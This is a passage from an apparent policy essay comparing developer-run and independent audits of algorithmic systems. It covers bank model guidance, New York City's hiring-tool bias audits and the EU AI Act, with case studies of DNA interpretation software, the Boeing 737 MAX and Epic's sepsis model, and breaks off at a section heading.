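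The revision mainly weakened the duty. Each bank remains responsible for its own practices, but the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Unlike a clinical laboratory with a new test, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided it takes extra care with the model's limitations.

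The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced both the change and a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of these systems. So the guidance on purchased models does not cover the products that banks are now most likely to buy without being able to inspect.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which uses "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general. Under the framework, systems whose failure would do more harm may call for more independent validation. A simple agent that can move money is treated as potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super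 Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the independence of their checks may vary with how much they rely on outside or continuously updated models. This flexibility is understandable because a bank cannot revalidate a model every time its developer changes it, but it leaves the bank's own testing weakest where the developer has the most control.

Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI suppliers during routine examinations.

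Bank regulators are also changing their general rules on suppliers. They call a supplier a "third party", although for an audit the supplier of a model is usually the developer. In September 2026 four agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on these relationships. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposal is non-binding and open for comment until 16 December 2026.

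Little is publicly known about how well banks validate purchased models, because banks treat validation reports as internal documents and what examiners tell a bank is confidential. Examiners can see a bank's work and hold it to account, but outsiders cannot compare one bank's validation with another's.

### Employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of the four regimes that always requires a third-party audit. It covers employers and employment agencies that screen people for jobs or promotion in the city using an automated tool, such as a program that scores CVs or recorded interviews. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, called the law one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

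An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

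The city's rules bar anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool from auditing it. They also bar anyone who works for the employer or the developer during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer and the developer therefore cannot use their own staff, but in practice one of them still pays the auditor.

A developer may commission one audit and give it to all its customers. The city's guidance permits this, but each employer remains responsible for making sure that a valid audit exists before it uses the tool. Whether the employer may rely on the audit then depends on whose data the auditor used:

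- An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data.
- An employer that has used the tool may rely on pooled data only if it gave the auditor data from its own use.
- If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The published summary must explain why, and how the auditor obtained the data.

A retailer that buys a CV-scoring tool in March, for example, has no results of its own, so it can rely on an audit that the developer commissioned the previous November using the records of 30 other companies. The retailer needs a new audit by the following November. By then it will have been scoring applicants for eight months, so it can rely on the developer's next pooled audit only if it contributes its own records.

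This is a more exact rule on reliance than anything in ASB 018. It recognises that a newcomer has nothing to test, and that an experienced user does. Its weakness is that the rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pool. The audit's main result is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Pooling can hide a bad ratio, as these invented figures show:

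| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 660 of 2,200 (30%) | 630 of 2,200 (28.6%) | 0.95 |

At the small employer, women are half as likely as men to be selected, a ratio of 0.5. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But because the employer contributed its data to the pool, it may publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, which gives readers no reason to suspect discrimination.

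Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The auditor also does not have to test whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. A bias audit is therefore much narrower than a crime laboratory's validation.

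Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, both less than 5%. A missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such tools or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other criteria can decide that the law does not apply and need not tell anyone.

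Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because the tools are fair, or because employers with bad results stopped using the tool or concluded that they were exempt. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, but the published audits are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and developers, and people in the field disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. An employer that wants an audit may depend on the developer for the records, and in that case the law's separation of the parties works only if the developer cooperates. *Auditing the Audits* (2025),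 by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, draws lessons from the published bias audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may not be actual violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

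The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An enforcer that starts from published audits will mostly find the employers that are trying to comply. The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain if they do not know that a tool screened them. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

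The law clearly names the employer and the auditor. Its problems arise mainly because it lets the employer judge whether the duty applies, and for at least two years nobody effectively checked that judgement.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the main duty to check high-risk systems to the developer, which it calls the provider. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and parts of law enforcement.

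For most of these uses, the developer does the whole assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. The developer must also have tested the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. The reports from US crime laboratories often lacked such thresholds.

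The main exception among the stand-alone uses is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Their developers may assess their own systems only if they fully apply recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

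The Act sets separate duties for the organisation using the system, which it calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. A clinical laboratory must test a system on its own cases before using it, but the Act does not generally require this of deployers.

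Instead, it relies on the developer's instructions, which must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances that could affect it. A hospital or bank in Europe would therefore be entitled to more information than the list of sample types that ASB 018 requires, but the accuracy figures would still come from the developer's tests.

Under EU rules, a deploying organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system, sells it under its own name, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties. Responsibility shifts in a similar way to US clinical laboratories when they modify a test. In both cases, a user can rely on the developer's evidence only while it uses the product that the developer assessed.

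Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that deploy AI: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do to them, and who will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, and notify the authority that supervises the market.

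In similar cases, the deploying organisation may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer. The Act does not define "similar". Suppose a Spanish bank buys a credit model whose developer assessed it for a bank in Germany. The analysis of which groups the model tends to score badly might still apply if the borrowers are alike, but the developer cannot describe how the Spanish bank's loan officers use the score or who can overrule it. The bank must also update the assessment when circumstances change. Even a careful assessment would only analyse possible harm, and the bank could complete it without running the model on any Spanish borrowers.

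DNA interpretation software could arguably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that help law enforcement evaluate the reliability of evidence. If so, the developer would normally assess its own program. A public forensic laboratory would have to write an impact assessment, but the Act would not require it to test the software on DNA mixtures of known composition. That duty would have to come from forensic rules, such as the UK guidance on testing with a laboratory's own staff and equipment.

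None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment to the AI Act, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit assessment were due to start in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). There are therefore no results yet on whether developers assess themselves honestly, or on how often deploying organisations reuse a developer's impact assessment.

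### The four regimes in late 2026

| Regime | Who must test | Who may do the work | What the user may take from the developer | What outsiders know of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical laboratories, 42 CFR 493.1253 (in force) | The laboratory, before it reports patient results | The laboratory must show its own ability; outside help is not expressly barred | Performance figures for an unmodified, FDA-cleared or approved test, as a target to match | Little, because laboratories need not publish |
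| US banks, 2026 model guidance (non-binding; excludes generative and agentic AI) | The bank is responsible for validation | The bank's staff or outside parties, with enough independence to challenge the model | Evidence about design, data and performance, even without the code | Little, because reports and examiners' findings are confidential |
| New York City employers, Local Law 144 (in force) | The employer must have a bias audit no more than a year old | Only an independent auditor, whom the developer may commission | A pooled audit, if the employer contributed data or has never used the tool | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits; the state found 17 potential violations where the city found one |
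| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The developer; some deploying organisations must also assess the impact on rights | Usually the developer itself; a notified body in some cases | The conformity assessment, the instructions and, in similar cases, an impact assessment | Nothing yet |

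## The case for and against audits conducted by the developer

The EU AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products, while New York City bars the developer of a hiring tool from auditing it. There are good arguments for each rule, but most apply to only one part of an audit. A developer is well placed to check its own code, but it would have difficulty finding out whether analysts in a county laboratory will notice when the program has gone wrong.

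### The case for the developer

The developer has the source code, earlier test results and reports of past faults. When a mixture produces a strange likelihood ratio, the developer can trace the calculation, while an outsider without the code has to guess at the cause. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, an article from a software trade group, makes the same point about AI in general: a company's own employees may already have the knowledge and technical skill needed for a thorough assessment.

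But people who know a method well can become too sure of it. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) met the developers of the two leading DNA programs to discuss how to establish the range in which such software is reliable. John Buckleton, of STRmix, agreed that the programs needed testing on different kinds of DNA mixture, but Mark Perlin, of TrueAllele, argued that this was unnecessary because his program's likelihood-ratio approach could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. PCAST (2017) rejected this argument in an addendum to its report on forensic science, because the ratio depends on assumptions about DNA data and will be wrong if they are. Perlin's company has nevertheless published many tests of TrueAllele. The episode is a reason to let someone other than the developer decide what needs testing, even if the developer has access to everything.

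A second argument is that the developer understands the method better than a small laboratory does. A case in Texas offers some support. Before laboratories had this software, many used a simpler statistic, the share of the population that an analyst could not exclude from a mixture. In 2015 Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some old results, and one changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The laboratories had changed how they applied the statistic, especially when some of a person's DNA was missing from the profile. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (PCAST, 2016) reports that the state's public safety department listed more than 24,000 mixture cases that might need review. Laboratories can evidently misapply a method for years without noticing. But the statistic had no software developer, and Texas got help from a panel of outside scientists. The case is good evidence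 that laboratories need expert help, though that help does not have to come from the developer.

Audits by the developer also take less work overall. If a hundred laboratories each prepare 300 mixtures, they make 30,000 in total, but each has only its own 300 to rely on. A developer could prepare 3,000 and give every customer a more precise estimate of the error rate for a tenth of the work. This saves work on tests of the code and of the range of samples the method can handle, but not on tests of a laboratory's own equipment and analysts, which someone has to do in each laboratory anyway.

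The laboratory work may also be cheaper than it sounds. PCAST estimated that preparing and amplifying hundreds of DNA mixtures takes a few weeks or less, although analysts then need time to interpret them. Sharing data saves money too, whoever runs the tests. Boston University has published 25,000 profiles from samples with one to five contributors, including some with damaged DNA, so anyone can test a program without preparing samples.

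The developer can also repair the bugs it finds, whereas a laboratory can only report them, avoid the affected samples and wait for a new version. But the developer may then test the repaired program on the same samples. Suppose a program wrongly excludes 12 of 400 true contributors, and the developer adjusts it until it excludes only 2. The new error rate of 0.5% partly measures how well the developer has fitted the program to those 400 people. The developer needs fresh samples to show that the repair works more widely, and a customer who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it used any.

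Finally, the developer profits from the product, so it arguably ought to pay for proving that it works. According to the opinion in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an unlimited STRmix licence costs about $27,000, and the proceeds support the New Zealand government institute that helped create the program. A developer with a hundred customers can spread the cost of testing across them more easily than a county can bear it alone. This is a good argument for making the developer pay for the tests, but other people could still design and run them. Having the developer pay the tester, however, creates problems of its own.

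BSA also objects to outside audits because they may expose trade secrets and personal data, and because the market for AI audits lacks agreed standards, oversight of auditors and enough qualified people. BSA represents companies that compulsory audits would burden, but a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also conceded that companies' internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones. NTIA still recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems in *AI System Evaluations* (2024), and wanted the government to help build up independent evaluation. BSA's point about the market is therefore a reason to delay compulsory outside audits, and it weakens as the market matures. Confidentiality will remain a problem, but a contract can limit what an auditor may disclose.

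### The case against, and the developers' replies

A developer may lose sales if it fails its own audit, so it has a reason to prefer easy tests and generous readings of the results. In a comment to NTIA, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the main US trade union federation, objected that certification often checks only whether a company followed guidelines that it or its industry had written.

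Developers can reply that a failure in court would hurt them more than a failed test, and that they do publish unflattering results. Gill and colleagues, several of whom develop DNA programs, describe an exercise in which users of a program called LRmix got ratios between 2,600 and 320 trillion for the same mixtures. They write that this variation came mainly from users' choices and was "not intrinsic to the software". That explanation is plausible, because users had to choose several of the program's inputs, but it also suits a developer. A self-interested tester can publish a bad number and explain it in a way that clears the product, so readers need enough of the data to judge the explanation.

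The developer usually chooses the test samples. The TrueAllele studies that PCAST found in 2016 used 7 and 17 four-person mixtures, all with relatively large amounts of DNA. The STRmix studies used much less DNA, but only two and three four-person mixtures. Neither set of studies could show how a program performs across the four-person mixtures that laboratories receive.

The developer also chooses the measure of success, and it has unusual freedom in that choice with DNA software because no mixture has a known correct likelihood ratio. Haned, Gill and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Software for Use in Forensic DNA Casework* for releasing source code, so that other scientists can carry out every part of a validation themselves. A developer that did this could still publish its own tests, and anyone who disagreed with its measure could apply another.

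A developer also cannot observe its customers' staff and working conditions from its own office. It can ask customers for data, as the STRmix developers did, but it sees only what they send.

Reporting templates, such as the one STRmix's developers provide, can spread one developer's omissions to all its customers. But a template also helps a small laboratory remember tests it might have skipped, and it would be easy to improve. If the STRmix developers added a line asking who estimated the number of contributors and what those people knew about the samples, every laboratory that used the template would have to answer.

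A user who took no part in the tests may not know when to distrust a result. As Jin and colleagues objected, New York did not test whether its analysts would recognise the false exclusions in its validation. Watching the program fail on a sample of known composition gives analysts some idea of what to look for. Without that experience, they have to rely on the description in the developer's report. Training can fill part of this gap, but a developer that provides the training also chooses which failures to show.

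Another weakness is that each developer mostly tests its own program, as a murder case in upstate New York showed. The programs were used to assess whether a tiny part of a DNA sample, about 1%, came from the defendant. STRmix gave a ratio of about 100,000 in favour of the DNA being his. Gill and colleagues did not know the ratio from the other program, TrueAllele, but thought it was plausibly just below 1, which would be slight evidence against. According to PCAST, the judge excluded the DNA evidence because there had been too little validity testing, and the defendant was later acquitted. Nobody knows which program was closer to the truth. Both developers could have audited their own programs honestly without discovering that the two would disagree on such a sample. To discover this, someone has to run both programs on the same known mixtures, and neither developer has much reason to pay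 for a comparison that might favour the other's program.

### PCAST's request and the pooled STRmix study

In its 2016 report, PCAST called it completely appropriate for developers to test their own programs, but said that establishing a method's validity also required studies by groups that had not developed it. Developers had done most of the studies published at the time. PCAST accepted the evidence only for DNA mixtures of up to three people, and for three-person mixtures only where each person had contributed at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA in total.

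PCAST wanted the new studies to answer four questions:

- How well does a program perform with more contributors, or when nobody knows how many there are?
- What happens when the contributors share much of their DNA, as relatives do?
- How does accuracy fall as the amount or proportion of a person's DNA falls?
- When and why do different programs disagree?

It also set general conditions for validation studies in forensic science. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, the examinees should not know the right answers, the testers should fix their plan of analysis in advance, and other scientists should be able to get the data.

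STRmix's developers welcomed PCAST's support for this type of software and pointed to their own extensive research. They also thought PCAST had missed a lot of testing that laboratories had done but never published, partly because journals rarely want routine validations. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018) collected these results in *A multi laboratory response to PCAST*, the pooled study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. Seven of the paper's 46 authors worked for the two institutes that developed STRmix, and most of the others worked for the laboratories that supplied the data.

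The work was divided better than the list of authors might suggest. The laboratories prepared the mixtures, determined their own settings and estimated the number of contributors "blind" under their normal procedures, so the study could measure how often real analysts miscount. They sent everything to ESR, the New Zealand institute, whose staff ran every mixture through the same version of STRmix. The developers did not choose the other laboratories' samples.

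It also went well beyond the limits that PCAST had accepted. The mixtures had three to six contributors, and in 2,293 of them at least one person had contributed less than 20% of the DNA.

The results on false inclusions were good. Bright and colleagues made about 20 million comparisons between the mixtures and simulated people who had not contributed to them. The check that New York's validation passed would have allowed up to 2,000 ratios above 10,000, and the study produced 20. The highest was about 506,000, and the check would have allowed up to about 40 ratios of that size. This evidence has value despite the developer's interest in the outcome, because other people had made the samples and the test follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio.

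The simulation, however, was limited to people unrelated to the contributors, as New York's validation was. The researchers also used the same table of DNA frequencies, for white Americans, to create the simulated people and to calculate the ratios, so the result is weak evidence about suspects from populations whose frequencies the table does not match well.

The number of mixtures also makes the study look larger than it was. Laboratories often made many mixtures by combining the DNA of a few volunteers, frequently their own staff, in different proportions. One laboratory's 69 three-person mixtures came from only two combinations of people. The 98 mixtures that analysts judged to have five contributors came from just 14 of the study's roughly 350 combinations. PCAST had criticized earlier studies for the same problem, because the way people's DNA overlaps strongly affects how hard a mixture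 is to interpret.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much repeated use of the same source reduces the information in a sample:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of mixtures, m is the average number made from each combination of people, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a combination, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For the 98 apparent five-person mixtures, m is 7. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 98 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) ≈ 25 independent mixtures. ρ is unknown, and the formula assumes groups of equal size, but the study is weaker on five-person mixtures than one would expect from its total.

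A more serious problem is that Bright and colleagues investigated results they knew to be suspicious, and changed some of them. The program had excluded some true contributors because a laboratory had sent the wrong reference profile. They corrected these errors and recalculated. In other cases the laboratory's instrument had failed to separate two neighbouring peaks, so they left that location out of the calculation. They disclosed both steps, which are reasonable in a test of the program's statistics. But they noticed the errors because they knew who had contributed to each mixture, and nobody knows that about DNA from a crime scene. The published results therefore omit some mistakes that could have reached a court.

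The developers' point of view is easier to see in how Bright and colleagues interpret miscounting. They write that when the count is wrong, the ratio for a true contributor is "correct or conservative", meaning that any error understates the evidence against that person. This makes sense if the true contributor is a guilty defendant. But if a defendant says that an acquaintance handled the gun, and the program wrongly excludes the acquaintance, the error hurts the defendant. A defence expert who designed the study would probably have counted false exclusions as ordinary errors.

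Bright and colleagues concluded that they had demonstrated STRmix's validity well beyond PCAST's limits and in the manner PCAST described. The first claim is mostly convincing for three- and four-person mixtures, but the second is too strong. PCAST had asked for studies done by, or at least including, independent groups with "no stake in the outcome". The laboratories were separate from the developers, but nearly all of them already used STRmix in casework, so a bad result could have cast doubt on their past cases. The researchers also left PCAST's fourth question, on disagreements between programs, for later work.

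US courts did not insist on PCAST's conditions. In Gissantaner, the person of interest matched a contributor who had left only 7% of the DNA in a three-person mixture, well below PCAST's 20% minimum. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts, who agreed that the program was reliable in general but disagreed about whether it was reliable in this case. The judge then excluded the result. The appeal court, in an opinion by Judge Sutton, ruled it admissible and called independent studies helpful but "not indispensable".

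A 2021 draft review of DNA mixture methods by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that there was too little public data to assess the methods' reliability independently. Several laboratories then invited the reviewers to inspect their validation studies in private. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), explains that NIST declined because people would merely have to trust NIST's reviewers instead of the laboratories. The same reasoning applies to an outside auditor who inspects a developer's files and publishes only a verdict.

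NIST also considered it inappropriate to apply overall statements about reliability to a particular case, because so many features of a sample affect the result. It was referring to statements about many programs and many kinds of sample, but much the same is true of pooled results from one program. A court with a degraded five-person mixture needs to know how the program performed on similar mixtures. Researchers have, however, made progress on PCAST's fourth question. In 2016, PCAST found few comparisons between programs and none by independent groups, while NIST's final review tabulates 20 published comparisons.

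### What Boeing was allowed to certify

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much more serious example of a developer checking its own product. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees, whom Boeing still managed, checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met the safety rules. The FAA could decide which tasks to keep, and it eventually delegated the safety assessment that covered MCAS. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An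 international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the fullest official account, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in an early simulator test, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. The committee described these employees as having conflicting loyalties, and also criticised commercial pressure within Boeing and weak supervision by the FAA.

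The Boeing case is the best evidence against leaving an audit to the developer, because someone had run the right test and got the warning. Boeing's superior knowledge of its product, the first argument for developer audits, did no good because it stayed inside the company. An independent tester would have had much less reason to keep quiet.

Other failures had less to do with who did the testing. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, so an outside tester who followed it could have made the same mistake. After the first crash, the FAA, which was independent of Boeing, estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It still made the bad decision to let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

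Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign them safety advisers from its own staff. It must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain decisions about critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. Supervisors face penalties if they interfere with employees acting for the FAA. Congress evidently thought the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers to do much of the checking, but it reduced Boeing's control over which facts and assumptions the regulator would see.

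### A sepsis model at a hospital

Hospitals had a less dramatic version of the problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, developed the model and offered it to hospitals that used its records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

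The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63.

The data covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed about two-thirds of the cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

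The researchers used patients from different hospitals and defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the developer's self-interest may not explain the whole gap between the two tests. Epic disputed the study and argued that hospitals should tune the model to their own needs. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This supports the argument that only the developer can repair the product, but it took outside tests to show how much repair the model needed.

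A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests how much the measured accuracy depends on which predictions are counted. The model ranked patients correctly about 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. The figure fell to about 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance for those made before doctors began to suspect an infection. The model's predictions apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as the tests and drugs they ordered, which makes it much less useful as a warning.

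All of these figures came from researchers at one hospital, who had nothing to gain from a flattering result. A developer that reported 87% would have given a true answer to an easy question, and an independent auditor who chose the same measure would have misled hospitals just as badly. Michigan's patients were protected because the people who designed the test knew when a doctor would need the warning.

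### Which faults came from the developer's role

The three cases contain both kinds of fault, and testing by a different party would have prevented only some of them.

| Fault | Would a different tester have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA about the slow response in the simulator | Probably, because an outsider would have had little reason to withhold it |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds | Perhaps not, because the FAA's guidance made the same assumption |
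| The pooled STRmix study treated false exclusions as conservative errors | A defence expert probably would have; a prosecution laboratory might not |
| The pooled study reused a few volunteers in many mixtures | No, because the laboratories themselves made the mixtures |
| The pooled study corrected errors found by checking against the known answers | Not unless the tester had fixed the plan of analysis in advance |
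| DNA software developers seldom compared their programs with rivals | Yes, if the tester had access to both programs |
| Epic's figures did not predict the model's performance in Michigan | Only a tester with Michigan's patients could have measured it |

Another tester would have avoided some of the faults, mostly those in what the developer disclosed, what it counted as an error and what it chose not to compare. Better samples and an analysis plan written before the results come in would remedy the rest, and would improve a developer's audit as much as anyone else's.

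The developer should therefore do much of the work. It should check the code, record and disclose faults, test every new version, and establish the method's limits using more samples than any one customer could prepare. It should also fix the faults others find and test each fix on samples it has not used before. It can also run the software for a laboratory's audit, as ESR did for the pooled study, if the laboratory makes the samples, has its own analysts count the contributors without knowing the answers, and keeps the uncorrected results. But the laboratory's analysts need to do some of the runs themselves, because the audit would not otherwise show whether they can spot a bad result.

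The developer should not alone decide what counts as a failure or how many are too many, and it should not be able to withhold unfavourable test results from the people who will depend on the product. Boeing's simulator result was useful only to someone with the power to delay the aircraft, and nobody with that power knew about it.

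## What third-party audits add, and what makes an auditor independent

A third party can do things that the developer and the laboratory have little reason or opportunity to do, such as publish a bad result, compare rival DNA programs, or test analysts on mixtures whose composition nobody in the laboratory knows. Mixtures made outside the laboratory are especially useful when the laboratory is small, because the people who make its mixtures may also have to interpret them.

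But an outside auditor can still depend on the developer. A consultant who has never worked for the company may use its test files, let it choose the questions and be paid by it. A useful definition of independence therefore has to cover more than who employs the auditor.

### Independence in method, management and money

An annex to IEEE 1012, a software engineering standard for checking software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts (IEEE, 2005). The annex is non-binding guidance. IEEE has since issued a newer edition, which also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2024).

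For an audit to be technically independent, the auditor's staff must not have helped build the software, and they should work out for themselves what it ought to do. They should also use their own test tools where they can. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a study of Space Shuttle software, advises auditors who have to share a tool with the developer to test the tool first, since a fault in it could hide a fault in the program. New York's laboratory ran this risk when it checked STRmix against a spreadsheet from STRmix's developers.

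Managerial independence means that the auditor belongs to a separate organisation and decides what to test, how and when to test it, and which problems to pursue. The auditor also reports its findings to the developer and to the people in charge of the project at the same time, without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the audit's budget, so the developer cannot stop an awkward test by cutting its funding.

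An auditor's independence is always relative to a particular organisation, and it is easy to be independent of the developer or the laboratory but not both. Suppose a county laboratory pays a university statistician to test a DNA program. The statistician makes new mixtures and writes new code to analyse the results, which gives the audit technical independence. But the program's licence forbids anyone to publish test results without the developer's consent, so the audit's managerial independence is weak. Because the laboratory pays, the statistician is financially independent of the developer but not of the laboratory.

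IEEE rates five common arrangements on the three parts:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the project's main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
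| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff of the developer who work alongside its programmers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE considers the modified arrangement financially independent because the checking has its own budget, but the National Academies pointed out that the checkers get their money and instructions from the same body as the programmers. A separate budget does little to protect the checkers' independence if the person who controls it is also responsible for meeting the delivery date.

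The US Air Force told the National Academies that outside checkers had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that developers took more care when a capable team was watching. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from the programmers, the longer their findings took to arrive. The integrated arrangement is meant to reduce this delay by giving up some technical independence.

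An auditor can have classical independence without being a private company. On the Trident submarine programme, one US Navy laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. NASA uses its own checking facility unless it approves another provider. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires independent checking for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for some smaller ones. The checker cannot be part of a company associated with the developer. If a project qualifies but NASA has no money to check it, the project must pay for the checking or obtain a waiver. A checker paid by the project presumably loses some of the financial independence that the entry requires.

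### More independence where the harm could be greater

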